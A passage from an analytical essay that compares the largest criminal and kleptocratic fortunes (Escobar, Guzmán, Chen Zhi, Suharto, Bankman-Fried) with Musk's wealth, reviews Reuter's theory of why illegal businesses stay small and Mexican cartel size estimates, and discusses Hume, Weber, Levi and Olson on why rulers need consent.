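| Chen Zhi | $15 billion | Value in October 2025 of bitcoin that he had apparently lost in 2020 |
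| Zhimin Qian | About $4.4 billion | Value in 2026 of bitcoin held in Britain |
| Suharto, Indonesia | $15–35 billion | Alleged total theft, 1967–1998 |
| Ferdinand Marcos, Philippines | $5–10 billion | Alleged total theft, 1972–1986 |
| Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire | $5 billion | Alleged total theft, 1965–1997 |
| Sani Abacha, Nigeria | $2–5 billion | Alleged total theft, 1993–1998 |

*Forbes* put Escobar on its first list of the world's billionaires in 1987 and kept him on it until 1993. It had no balance sheet for him, and most of what he owned was hidden or held in other people's names. Popular accounts often put his fortune at $30 billion, which would have made him much richer than anyone on the 1987 list.

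Guzmán led Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. After a New York jury convicted him in 2019, the judge ordered him to forfeit $12.6 billion. Prosecutors calculated that sum by multiplying the quantities of drugs in the trial evidence by average prices, and cocaine accounted for more than $11 billion of it. They did not deduct the cost of the drugs or try to establish how much Guzmán had kept. One of his lawyers said the government had never located any of the money. The sum averages about $500 million a year over 25 years, or about 8 per cent of the export revenue that Kilmer and colleagues estimated for all Mexican groups. *Forbes* estimated his wealth at about $1 billion.

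A forfeiture order can far exceed the offender's fortune. In 2009 a court ordered Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, to forfeit about $170 billion, a total that counted money flowing through his accounts over many years. He and his wife had declared assets of a little over $800 million.

Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and secretly passed its customers' deposits to his trading firm. FTX was a registered company, so he could sell shares in it, which a drug trafficker cannot do with a cartel. His fortune consisted largely of FTX shares and tokens FTX had issued, so it would keep its value only as long as nobody knew the deposits were missing. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, the fortune disappeared within days. A judge later ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

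### The Chen Zhi case

Chen Zhi founded the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with interests in property, banking and retail. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged him with running a fraud from at least ten fortified compounds in Cambodia. Prosecutors allege that workers held there under threat of violence befriended strangers online and drew them into fake cryptocurrency investments, according to *Byteing Back* (Cioffi 2026). At the same time, the Department of Justice sought ownership of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, in the largest civil forfeiture action in its history.

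Chen may have had no control of these coins for nearly five years. VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ* reports that on 29 December 2020 hackers emptied the digital wallets of LuBian, the Prince Group's bitcoin-mining business. In two hours they took 127,272 bitcoin, worth $3.5 billion at the time. Chen and his company sent about 1,500 messages over the bitcoin network offering the thief a reward for returning the coins, but got no answer. The nearly identical number suggests that these are the coins the United States now holds. If so, Chen's holding was worth $3.5 billion when he lost it, and most of the $15 billion comes from a later rise in the price of bitcoin.

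Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, where the authorities are investigating him. He remains under indictment in the United States, and the forfeiture case continues without him in a federal court in Brooklyn. Dozens of parties claim the coins. On 10 March, Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the government had not connected the bitcoin to any crime and should have to explain how it obtained the coins. Prosecutors replied that he has no standing to take part. The price of bitcoin had fallen by the time of VnExpress' report, leaving the coins worth about $9 billion. The outcome will matter for this record because legally mined coins would not be criminal proceeds.

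At the same price, the 61,896 bitcoin in Zhimin Qian's case would be worth about $4.4 billion. Qian defrauded more than 100,000 investors in China, converted much of the money into bitcoin and fled to Britain, where police seized the coins. Their ownership is also unsettled. A British court ruled on 12 October 2026 that Chinese law governs the victims' claims, and a court in Tianjin has opened its own confiscation proceedings, according to EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026).

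### Rulers who stole from office

The figures for the four rulers come from the *Global Corruption Report* (2004) by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. Transparency International compiled its list from published estimates of what political leaders had allegedly embezzled, and did not claim that the ten leaders on it were the most corrupt in the world.

These estimates are at least as uncertain as those for drug traffickers. The highest estimate for Suharto is more than twice the lowest, partly because people disagree about how much of his children's business wealth to count as stolen. Swiss authorities searched for Mobutu's supposed billions after his fall and found only about $7 million in the country's banks. He may have hidden the rest elsewhere, spent it on keeping his supporters loyal, or never had it. The total a ruler stole over thirty years also differs from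 the fortune he held, because it includes whatever he spent or gave away.

If the estimates are roughly right, the largest fortunes made through political office exceed the largest made from drug trafficking. Even the low estimate for Suharto is about seven times the fortune *Forbes* credited to Escobar, or about five times after adjusting for inflation between 1987 and 1998. A ruler can take a share of taxes, state contracts, foreign loans and bank credit across a whole economy, and he appoints the officials who might stop him.

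All four leaders gained office before they made the fortunes attributed to them. Suharto, Mobutu and Abacha were army officers who seized power, and Marcos won an election in 1965 before imposing martial law. But the list is weak evidence on whether great illegitimate fortunes come from power or lead to it, because Transparency International chose only political leaders and counted only what they had allegedly taken in office. A president who had bought his way into office with drug money would look much the same on the list as the others.

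None of the private criminals in the table went on to rule a country, although several bought some influence. Escobar briefly held a seat in Colombia's Congress. US prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of using stolen customer money for more than $100 million in political donations. They also allege that Prince Group executives bribed officials to learn of police raids in advance, and that Chen and his associates used political influence to protect the compounds from two Chinese security ministries. The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans Bought* notes that one of those ministries had custody of Chen when he arrived back in China.

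The evidence supports only the narrow claim that rulers have made more money than drug traffickers and that no private criminal in the table used his money to take control of a government. It does not show that power is the only route to the largest sums, since Bankman-Fried held no office and his peak wealth falls in the middle of Suharto's range. However, Bankman-Fried's wealth was much less solid and lasted perhaps two years, whereas Suharto's family kept much of theirs after he fell from power.

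### Against the largest legal fortune

Elon Musk's fortune has grown so quickly that any ratio based on it depends heavily on the date. *Forbes* estimated it at $195 billion in 2024 and $342 billion in 2025, according to *Trilionário* (Associated Press, 2026). It was $839 billion in March 2026, reached $1.1 trillion in June, when his rocket company SpaceX listed its shares, and fell below $1 trillion a few days later. *Forbes* again put it at about $1 trillion on 5 October, and the next day *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) reported his return to that mark. Bloomberg's rival index had put it at $902 billion on 29 September.

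Nearly all of Musk's wealth is in shares, and he could not sell them all at the current price. His wealth can change in one day by more than any illegitimate fortune on record. It rose by $61 billion on Friday 2 October, according to Radio Generation's *Elon Musk reclaims trillionaire status as Tesla, SpaceX shares surge*. That is well above the highest estimate of what Suharto stole over three decades.

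Dividing $1 trillion by each figure in the table gives about 500 for Escobar, 110 for Chen's bitcoin at $9 billion, 80 for Guzmán and 38 for Bankman-Fried. The ratio for Guzmán is not meaningful because it compares a fortune with gross sales over 25 years. His sales of $500 million a year are better compared with company revenue, and they are less than 0.25% of the 2018 revenue of each of the seventeen largest companies. The ratio for Escobar compares two fortunes but does not adjust for changes in prices and share values between 1987 and 2026.

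Comparisons at the same date are more useful. The richest person on the 1987 *Forbes* list was Yoshiaki Tsutsumi, a Japanese property and railway owner with about $20 billion, at most ten times Escobar's fortune. In 1998 *Forbes* credited Bill Gates with $51 billion, 1.5 to 3.5 times what Suharto had allegedly stolen. On the 2022 list Musk had $219 billion, nine times Bankman-Fried's $24 billion. *Forbes* valued both fortunes in the same way, and both were mainly paper wealth. In October 2025 Musk had about $500 billion, some 33 times the value of the disputed bitcoin.

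The most successful criminals of the past forty years reached perhaps a tenth of the largest legal fortune of their time, and one ruler may have reached between a quarter and two-thirds of it. The much wider gaps in 2026 mostly reflect the rise in Musk's shares and are poor evidence of a change in what crime can earn.

### Fortunes that nobody has found

Everyone in the table attracted the attention of prosecutors, investigators or journalists. A more careful criminal might own far more and appear in no record. But if he earned his money in an illegal market, the size of that market limits how much he could have made.

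If the head of one of Mexico's seven major organisations received an equal share of the $6.6 billion in annual export revenue, kept a third of it as personal profit and spent nothing for twenty years, he would have about $6 billion. Investing it all at 7 per cent a year would give him about $13 billion. These assumptions are generous, since he would have to pay no partners, lose nothing to seizures and invest without attracting suspicion.

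The market estimates might be too low, but tripling the result still gives only about $39 billion. No plausible figures allow for a hidden drug fortune of $1 trillion. Pietschmann and Walker thought the world drug market was worth $200 billion to $400 billion a year, so one person would have had to collect everything users worldwide spent for at least two and a half years, without paying anyone. The same reasoning doesn't rule out a trafficker several times richer than *Forbes* believed Escobar to be.

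This limit applies to what a criminal can earn, and much less to what his savings might later be worth. LuBian's bitcoin more than quadrupled in value in under five years without any further crime. A trafficker who had put $100 million into bitcoin early enough and kept it could now have a fortune unrelated to the size of the drug market.

Thieves and fraudsters take existing wealth and do not depend on an illegal market, so their limit is what their victims own, which may be a state treasury or the savings of millions of people. The theft from LuBian took two hours, and no court has established who did it. A Chinese government agency has accused the United States, and American officials have not explained how they got the coins. Anyone could see the bitcoin on a public ledger during those years, but outsiders could not tell who controlled it, so in at least this case an unknown person or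 organisation held billions of dollars in stolen assets.

The reasoning is weakest for crimes committed inside legal businesses. Market estimates for drugs or extortion do not measure how much of a respectable company's value comes from false accounts, bribed officials or insider dealing. In 2005 a Tokyo court convicted Tsutsumi, the richest man on the 1987 list, of insider trading and falsifying shareholder records. His conviction shows how hard it can be to separate criminal wealth from legal wealth, though it does not make his whole fortune criminal. An undetected fraudster on that scale would probably appear on the *Forbes* list as a successful businessman, as Bankman-Fried did in 2022.

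## Why illegal businesses stay small

How rich a trafficker can become depends partly on how large a business he can run. In *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, the economist Peter Reuter (1985) argued that sellers of an illegal product lose most of the tools that let legal companies grow.

### The New York study

Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein had already studied three illegal trades in New York in the mid-1970s: bookmaking, loansharking and "numbers", an illegal lottery. Since Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on organised crime around 1950, official agencies had claimed that in many cities a single group controlled such markets through violence and corrupt police. Reuter and Rubinstein instead found many small, often short-lived businesses. Newcomers could enter large parts of all three markets without facing threats. One group of sports bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because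 it could not identify and coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could use.

New York may be unusual. It is the largest American city, and each of its five boroughs has its own district attorney, which makes protection from the law harder to buy. It was also thought to be home to five Mafia families, whose rivalry could have prevented any one of them from taking control. Reuter raised these doubts himself and wrote the 1985 essay to show why, on economic grounds, the same result should hold elsewhere. The essay is therefore mainly theoretical, and its evidence on drug markets comes largely from court documents, Senate hearings and investigators' files.

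### The informant

Reuter began with three direct effects of illegality. Courts will not enforce a business's contracts, the police can seize its assets whenever they find them, and everyone involved risks prison. These effects vary in strength. A heroin dealer faces a far longer sentence than someone who sells numbers tickets, and seizure hurts most where a business needs expensive equipment.

The risks of seizure and prison make information about an illegal business dangerous to its owner. Police usually rank the people in an illegal market by importance, and a minor figure can generally stay free by giving evidence against a more important one. Everyone in the market knows this, so an owner has reason to fear anyone who can identify him. Even people who wish him no harm may give evidence against him to stay free if they are arrested.

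Employees are the greatest danger to an illegal business because they know about past deals and can tell the police when the next one will happen. Reuter describes how a heroin wholesaler who needs workers to dilute the drug can protect himself by recruiting them through agents and hiding his name. He can have those who must know more wait in a certain café every Thursday for instructions about a deal that evening. These precautions take time and prevent him from running one large, efficient workplace.

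The owner must also secure the loyalty of the people who do know him. He can pay them well, but that raises his costs. Threats are expensive too, because he has to hire men to make them credible and pay workers extra for the risk of being wrongly suspected. He can trust relatives more, but he has only so many. In trades with light penalties, loyalty may not have cost much. In the mid-1970s, a New York numbers clerk earned about $200 a week and a bank teller about $175.

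The more members an illegal business has, the more likely it is that one of them will be caught and talk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each member has a 2 per cent chance each year of being caught by the police and talking. With ten members, the chance that at least one talks in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With a hundred members, it is about 87 per cent. At these rates, the smaller business would last about five years on average before someone talked, and the larger one about six months.

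This calculation assumes that every member can identify the owner and that each member's risk is independent of the others'. If only ten of the hundred know who he is, his exposure falls back to 18 per cent, so he can expand by adding layers of people who never meet him. The risks may also not be independent, because one informant can lead the police to several more. The risk of informants limits how many people an owner can deal with directly and raises the cost of managing everyone else.

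### Suppliers, lenders and buyers

An owner could reduce his dependence on outsiders by hiring employees to do their work. Reuter thought it was unclear in theory whether this would be safer, because a supplier may betray several customers to save himself, while an employee has only one employer to betray but knows more about him. In practice, illegal businesses seemed to do little of this. Heroin importers, wholesalers and retailers traded with one another as separate businesses. Marijuana importers hired independent pilots, one of whom testified that he earned $60,000 for a small planeload, and drug agents set up undercover air services to exploit this. Reuter suggested that unstable careers were part of the reason, since an employer has little incentive to train someone who may soon be in prison. Reliable staff were also scarce, and an undercover policeman who rose quickly in a numbers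 business attributed his success to turning up on time.

Reuter thought access to credit was possibly the most important constraint. A bank can lend to an airline because it can read audited accounts, claim the aircraft if the airline defaults and expect the company to outlive its managers. Someone who lends to a bookmaker has none of these assurances. No reputable auditor would check the books, and a disreputable one who worked for several illegal businesses would know enough about them to make an ideal informant. If the bookmaker dies or goes to prison, his successors can deny that they owe anything.

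Lenders also cannot tell careful bookmakers from reckless ones, so they charge all of them a high rate. The careful ones refuse to pay it, so the remaining borrowers are riskier and lenders have reason to raise the rate again. In the end, only the most reckless may be able to borrow.

Without loans or outside investors, a business can grow only from its own profits. This was a serious problem for a numbers business, which needed a reserve of perhaps six months' gross earnings to cover days when many customers won. But a heroin importer could double his capital with one successful shipment, so he needed a lender much less. The constraint that Reuter considered most important is therefore fairly weak in drug trafficking, where Escobar and Guzmán made their money.

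Illegal businesses also struggle to grow through advertising, because it would help the police find them. A national brewery can reach each drinker on television for less than a local brewery can, but an illegal business can't safely use that advantage of size. Its customers therefore stay loyal to the dealer they know, and often don't know whom he works for. Some New York heroin retailers reportedly put brand names on their product, and several Chicago numbers businesses borrowed the names of rock groups, but none of them could sue a competitor who copied the name.

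The owner of an illegal business has little to sell when he retires. His equipment accounts for a small part of the profits, his dealers have the relationships with customers, and his staff obey him partly because he is known to be honest and willing to use force. A buyer without such a reputation might lose the business to its employees, which helps explain why illegal businesses often pass to relatives. An owner close to retirement also has good reason to stop investing in the business and buy legal assets he can leave to his children.

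An illegal business can add much less to its owner's wealth than a legal company with the same profit. Suppose each makes a profit of $1 billion a year. Investors might pay $20 billion for the legal company, or twenty times its yearly profit. If the illegal business will last five years and nobody will buy it, its owner can get at most $5 billion from it. Because he has to wait for the money, it is worth only about $4.3 billion today at a return of 5 per cent a year. That is the return at which a constant profit that lasted for ever would be worth twenty times its yearly amount.

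This explains part of the gap between the largest legal and criminal fortunes. The price of Musk's shares includes the profits investors expect his companies to make. A trafficker has only the profits he has already collected and kept, plus any returns from investing them. Even if his business were as profitable as a large legal company, he would probably be much poorer than that company's owner.

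### Smaller than a legal competitor

Reuter argued that illegality makes businesses smaller than they would be if their product were legal. He thought, for example, that companies resembling the big tobacco firms might supply marijuana if it were legal. He offered no theoretical result about the absolute size of illegal businesses, so one with 30,000 workers would fit the theory if a legal business in the same trade would have had 100,000.

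This caution makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody can observe a fully legal version of today's heroin trade. It also means that nobody can use the theory to estimate a maximum size, in dollars or members, without first estimating how large the legal business would have been.

### Violence and bribery

A criminal might escape these limits if he could eliminate his competitors, by force or by paying the police to arrest them. Reuter accepted that both methods had sometimes worked. According to the Kefauver hearings, a group of criminals controlled bookmaking in Miami around 1950 with the help of corrupt police, who in effect licensed bookmakers and collected payments from them.

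An arrangement in which corrupt police arrest everyone except one favoured operator works best when their force has sole authority. When Kefauver held his hearings in New York, only the city police were responsible for enforcing the gambling laws. By 1970 the FBI, the federal tax authority and a state commission could also investigate, so arresting the favoured operator's rivals would give them a reason to talk to those agencies. A corrupt force might prefer to take small bribes from many people and arrest the most conspicuous operators, who were the most likely to attract an honest investigator. Corruption of this kind could break up a market instead of concentrating it.

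Violence has a similar weakness, because men willing to fight for pay are easy to find in a large city. If a gang of 100 controls a profitable market, a rival can hire 110 and take it. The first gang can prevent this by hiring enough men that a challenger could not profit from hiring more, but then wages use up the extra income from the monopoly. A gang leader with a fearsome reputation can dismiss some of his men to save on wages, because rivals who do not know how many remain may stay away, but the same reputation also attracts the police.

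A gang must also be able to find the people it wants to threaten. Numbers sellers met their customers face to face at known places, and bars that sold illegal alcohol during Prohibition had fixed addresses, so both were easy for enforcers to find. Telephone bookmakers and marijuana dealers were much harder to locate. The American Mafia apparently controlled heroin imports until about 1965 through its contacts with European processors and its influence over the New York docks and police. It lost control when Mexican and other suppliers opened new routes.

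### Efficiency and security

Later researchers describe an efficiency/security trade-off, in which every criminal group has to balance secrecy against getting things done (Morselli et al., 2007). *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models this trade-off for terrorist groups. When members share information widely, the group works better, but a captured member can reveal more. The best structure therefore depends on police resources and on how police are allowed to question prisoners.

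In drug trafficking, the dilemma is sharpest for brokers, who connect otherwise separate parts of a network. Calderoni (2012), in *The structure of drug trafficking mafias*, explains that brokers succeed because they control information and can bring in resources the rest of the group could not reach. But each new connection is another person who can identify the broker. A broker can reduce this danger by dealing with fewer people and doing less business.

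The strength of the trade-off changes with the setting, so it does not set a fixed maximum size. If the police become less effective, the same group can communicate more freely and grow. This makes the trade-off a structural constraint in the sense used earlier.

### The Mexican cartels

Mexico's drug-trafficking groups are the hardest case for a theory that illegal businesses stay small. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) estimates that they had between 160,000 and 185,000 members in 2022 and had to recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. The Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Prieto-Curiel works, attributes 17.9 per cent of the members to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and 8.9 per cent to the Sinaloa Cartel, or about 31,000 and 16,000 people if the total was 175,000.

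Nobody has counted cartel members, so Prieto-Curiel and colleagues inferred their numbers from a model in which groups gain members through recruitment and lose them through killings, imprisonment and other departures. They had national figures for homicides, missing persons and imprisonment, but these didn't show who belonged to a cartel. They assumed that cartel members accounted for 10 per cent of deaths and 5 per cent of imprisonments.

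In a commentary published with the study, Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) called these shares "weakly justified". If both were twice as high, the cartels could be twice as large and the model would work essentially the same way. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law...*, made the related objection that losses alone cannot show how many members the cartels have. If they had to replace 1,000 lost members, a force of 100,000 could do so by recruiting 1 per cent of its size, and a force of 50,000 by recruiting 2 per cent.

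The figures for individual groups are weaker still. The model covers 150 groups and requires 22,350 numbers to describe how strongly each group fights each of the others. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues calculated these numbers from patchy data on conflicts and alliances. They also assumed that the second-largest group started at half the size of the largest, the third-largest at a third, and so on. Rojas concluded that the resulting distribution was a product of these assumptions. He noted that the assumed starting sizes would give each of the fifty smallest groups only about 190 to 280 members, which he considered too few to hold much territory.

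Reuter was one of the critics, and huge cartels would count against his theory, but Rojas raised much the same objection in a separate paper. Even if the true number were only a quarter of the estimate, Jalisco would still have nearly 8,000 members, far more than any business in the New York study, so the criticism doesn't show that the cartels are small.

However, membership is a poor measure of a business's size. Caulkins and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether to count part-time workers, poppy farmers or chemists. They also suggest that many members may defend territory or intimidate officials instead of selling drugs. A group that needs thousands of gunmen to protect its trade may be less profitable than a smaller business whose property the courts would protect.

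Jalisco also shows that a criminal leader can run a very large organisation without exposing himself to everyone in it. By the estimates above, about 5,500 cartel members went to prison each year, of whom about 1,000 would have been from Jalisco. Yet its leader, Nemesio Oseguera, stayed in charge until a military operation led to his death in February 2026. According to AS/COA, a New York organisation that follows Latin American affairs, pay records that the authorities allegedly found in his cabin showed that low-ranking members earned as little as $140 a week. People paid so little may never have met anyone who could lead the police to him.

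The wider history of the trade fits Reuter's account of bribery rather well. For many years before 2007, most of the illegal drugs exported to the United States passed through Mexico, but the country had only a third as many killings as in 2020. Caulkins and colleagues report the usual explanation, which is that a corrupt settlement linked the long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party to the cartel leaders, who were then few. The settlement broke down after Felipe Calderón became president in 2006 and attacked the cartels. Reuter expected a few groups to dominate where a central authority can sell protection, as in the earlier period. But this is one country's history, and the count of 150 groups in the later period is uncertain.

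### Mafias that outlive their founders

Reuter expected most illegal businesses to close when their owner died or went to prison. The Sicilian Cosa Nostra, the Japanese yakuza and the Chinese triads have lasted for generations, but Reuter and Tonry describe such mafias as rare exceptions, found in only a few countries.

The exception makes more sense if a mafia profits mainly from its reputation for violence rather than from trade. In his 1985 essay, Reuter noted that many illegal businesspeople were clients of organised crime groups, not members. The groups' main asset was a reputation for violence, which belonged to the organisation as well as to its current leaders. They could use it to settle disputes, extort money or gain influence over legal institutions such as trade unions. The sociologist Diego Gambetta similarly described the Sicilian mafia as a seller of private protection. Such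 a mafia can profit because traders in illegal markets cannot sue one another and need someone else to enforce their agreements.

Reuter and Tonry report that, according to wiretaps and court cases in Italy, otherwise legitimate businesspeople hire mafiosi to collect debts because mafiosi are faster, cheaper and more effective than the courts. They also cite work by the Italian sociologist Maurizio Catino, who found that mafias with ways of settling internal conflicts have historically had lower homicide rates than other criminal groups. These methods may also help a mafia survive its leader's death by preventing a fight over who succeeds him.

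Mafias show that criminal organisations can last, but they are much weaker evidence that illegal trading businesses can grow large. Small, specialised businesses run human smuggling, one of the largest illegal markets, even in Sicily and on the US-Mexico border, where large criminal organisations operate.

### The seizure rate

The risk of seizure, one of Reuter's three effects, looks much too weak to limit anyone's wealth. In 2011 the UN Information Service publicised a seizure rate of under 1 per cent for illicit money. The rate may have changed since, but even if the true flow of illicit money were half as large as estimated, it would still be under 2 per cent. In 2006 Levi and Reuter also judged that the sums recovered were very small compared with criminals' income, or even their profits.

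If a criminal lost 1 per cent of his fortune to the state every year, he would still have about 82 per cent of it after twenty years, before any investment returns. Legal owners usually lose far more to tax. The average rate may understate the risk of seizure for a very large fortune, but on this evidence seizure alone cannot set the upper limit on criminal wealth.

Arrest may be a more serious threat than the loss of goods. *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) follows a group of Montreal importers through a two-year investigation in which police seized eleven shipments but arrested nobody until the final phase. The importers evidently kept trying despite their losses, since the seizures continued.

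A defender of the theory could reply that the seizure rate is low because criminals take care to avoid seizure by hiding their money, dividing their businesses and staying small. These precautions would cost them profits that never appear in the statistics. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any seizure rate, so it needs separate evidence that the precautions are expensive. Heroin prices provide some. Reuter reported that the price could rise as much as a hundredfold between production and final sale, and he thought that most of the final price paid distributors for their time and risks. He admitted that the split between time and risk was speculative, and the risks include prison and violence as well as seizure.

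### How much of the theory holds up

The argument about a business's sale value is the most secure part of the theory, because it does not depend on how much money the police seize or how honest they are. As long as no court will recognise a buyer's claim to a cartel, its owner cannot sell it for the value of its future profits, as a company founder can. The argument does not cover profits already earned, which the owner can put into legal property. Reuter thought the risk of a tax investigation was modest, since American authorities brought no more than 3,500 criminal tax indictments a year in the late 1970s.

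The informant argument explains the structure of criminal organisations better than their size. It also applies only where police can act on what informants tell them, so the risk of informants should limit a trafficker more in the Netherlands than in parts of Mexico. Bribery and violence seem to produce lasting monopolies only in special conditions, although Reuter's evidence for this came mostly from American cities.

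These arguments do not apply in the same way to a fraudster inside a legal company, such as Bankman-Fried, because he can advertise and sign enforceable contracts until the fraud is discovered. The theory also does not explain why the largest cartels have not taken over a government. Even by much lower estimates, they have thousands of members, many of them armed, so small size cannot be the reason.

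## Why rulers need consent

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that the Jalisco cartel had about 31,000 members in 2022, or one for every 4,200 people in Mexico. A force that size can terrorise a city, but it cannot watch a whole country. Political thinkers have long argued that no ruler has enough force to make everyone obey, and that money cannot make up for the shortfall.

### Hume on opinion

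In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. He reasoned that governors must depend on people's opinion because the governed always have more force. He applied this even to military despotisms. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own soldiers by their opinion.

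Opinion of interest, in Hume's terms, is the belief that government benefits people in general and that the present one is as good as any that could easily replace it. Opinion of right is a belief about who is entitled to power or property, and Hume thought that people come to believe any government has a right to power if it has lasted long enough. Only this belief in a right to power amounts to legitimacy. A population that thought its ruler a usurper but feared the chaos of replacing him would still meet Hume's condition. "Consent" therefore has to mean willing cooperation for any reason. It need not involve a promise, and *Of the Original Contract* disputes the theory that governments rest on one.

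Rulers use fear and reward, but Hume argued that neither can create authority from nothing. A tyrant can overpower only a few people himself, so anyone who fears him is afraid of the people who will carry out his orders. The rest of his power depends on his subjects' own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". A soldier may despise the tyrant and still obey because he expects the other soldiers to obey.

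Hume's argument about reward is less convincing. He thought people expect favours only from someone who has authority or seems likely to get it, but a trafficker can pay a police chief in cash the day they meet. Elsewhere in the essay, Hume argues more convincingly that wealth is not enough because a rich class with no place in the constitution has no pretext for taking charge, and the public will side with the old government. If the constitution gives that class even a small share of power, as it gave the House of Commons, the class can gradually extend it. He also observed that the Crown could influence elections held every seven years, but that no revenue could win people over on every vote. A trafficker who tried to govern by bribery would face the same problem.

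### How many enforcers a ruler needs

Suppose one enforcer can police 50 unwilling subjects or 500 willing ones (the ratios are invented). A ruler with ten million subjects then needs 200,000 enforcers if nobody is willing and 20,000 if everybody is. If 90% are willing, he needs 38,000, more than half of them to police the unwilling 10%.

The lowest wage in the alleged Jalisco pay records was $140 a week. At that rate, 200,000 enforcers would cost about $1.5 billion a year and 20,000 about $150 million. The 2010 estimates by Kilmer and colleagues imply that each major Mexican group earned an average of about $940 million from exports, before costs. Such a group might afford the smaller force but not the larger one. Once in power, it could also tax its subjects, though collecting taxes from unwilling people is expensive.

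A ruler with 200,000 enforcers needs them to stay loyal. If they are unwilling, and one overseer can watch 50 of them, the ruler needs 4,000 overseers, 80 people to watch the overseers and two to watch those 80. This adds only about 2 per cent to the payroll, but the overseers could not stop the enforcers, who are armed and organised, from changing sides together. Rulers have so far depended on people, though machines that could enforce orders without having to be persuaded would change this.

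### Weber on the ruler's staff

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined the state as a body of people who, inside their own borders, succeed in claiming a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Others may use force only as far as the state permits. By this definition, a cartel that outguns the local police has broken the state's monopoly but has not gained its own, because people would also have to see its violence as rightful.

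Weber traced that belief to tradition, charisma or legality in both the lecture and his later book. His historical examples of charismatic leaders included the gang leader, the prophet and the elected warlord. But he noted that a warlord's followers live off plunder and confiscation, which he considered exceptional sources of income, whereas organised rule requires continuous administration.

Weber thought officials obeyed for pay and social honour as well as out of belief. He called the fear of losing the pay and honour the "final and decisive basis" of their solidarity with the ruler. This fits awkwardly with his view, in the later book, that purely material ties between a chief and his staff are unstable. The two views may be compatible because honour is not a material reward. A government can give a police officer a salary, a rank and public respect. A trafficker can pay many times the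 salary, but the officer has to hide the money and may lose his rank if anyone finds out.

Weber also distinguished staff who own the means of administration from staff who do not. A feudal vassal brought his own equipment to war and paid the costs of governing his district himself. A modern official owns neither the money he pays out nor the weapons he controls. So a trafficker who bribes a police commander gains the use of a force that the commander does not own. If the government dismisses the commander, the officers will take orders from his successor, and the trafficker has to start again with the successor.

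### Levi on taxes and military service

The political scientist Margaret Levi (not Reuter's co-author Michael Levi) has studied why people pay taxes and fight for governments that could not force all of them to do so. She calls much of this behaviour quasi-voluntary compliance. Elemo's *Citizen Compliance* explains that it is voluntary because taxpayers choose to pay, and "quasi" because the state will punish those who don't if it catches them. People choose to pay when they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers are paying too.

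*Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi 2019) separates trust in a government from belief in its legitimacy. People with neither comply only under coercion. People who trust the government comply as long as it makes free-riders comply too. If they also think it legitimate, they comply without coercion or the assurance that free-riders will be made to comply. For example, in Canada during the two world wars, English speakers volunteered in large numbers, but French speakers resisted. They thought the government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and that it could constitutionally consider conscription only if Canada were invaded.

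Levi admits that her three conditions would be extremely hard to test by varying them. Surveys are easier to run, but they record attitudes more reliably than behaviour. In the 2008 survey that Elemo used, 66 per cent of Nigerians agreed that the tax department always has the right to make people pay. Only about 30 per cent reported paying income tax in the previous year, though many of the others may not have owed any.

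Criminals can also earn trust. In some Brazilian favelas and Indian slums, according to Levi, people trust gangs more than the police, but it is far from clear that they see the gangs as legitimate. She thinks legitimacy based only on services and security is very limited, and arguably not legitimacy at all. If so, a gang that hands out food and keeps order can expect cooperation while it does so, but probably not after it runs short of money or starts losing to the army.

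### Olson's settled bandit

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) explained the origin of government without assuming that anyone believed in a right to rule. He started from a puzzle about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Warlords taxed their subjects heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed, even though the bandits robbed them and left, while he robbed them continuously.

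A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. His victims learn this and stop producing, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can take a share of what people produce every year. He therefore gains more by taking only part of it, as a regular tax, and protecting his taxpayers, which encourages them to keep producing.

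Suppose output is 100(1 − t) when the bandit takes a share t of it. Output is then 100 with no tax and zero with a tax of 100 per cent. The bandit collects the tax rate times output, or 100t(1 − t). At a rate of 30 per cent, output is 70 and he gets 21. At 50 per cent, output is 50 and he gets 25. At 70 per cent, output is 30 and he gets 21 again. His takings are highest at 50 per cent, because above that rate he loses more from lower output than he gains from the higher tax.

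This also gives him a reason to spend money on his subjects. If clearing the roads of thieves costs him 4 and raises output from 50 to 60, his half share rises from 25 to 30, so he gains 1 after costs. At a tax rate of one half, any public work pays for itself if it raises output by more than twice what it costs him.

A ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to stay. If a mill yields a tenth of its value in tax each year, then, ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last less than ten years gains more by seizing it. Olson concluded that an autocrat with no reason to care about the future has the incentives of a roving bandit. A trafficker with police and rivals after him may well expect a short reign, so he could plunder a place that a more secure ruler would gain more from taxing. Some armed groups, however, including ones in eastern Congo, have settled down and collected taxes.

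Rulers still depend on opinion in Olson's theory. Subjects who prefer a settled bandit to the alternatives have what Hume called an opinion of interest, even if they think him a thief. The theory also treats the bandit as a single decision-maker and does not explain why his armed men obey him instead of replacing him.

### Renaming the winners

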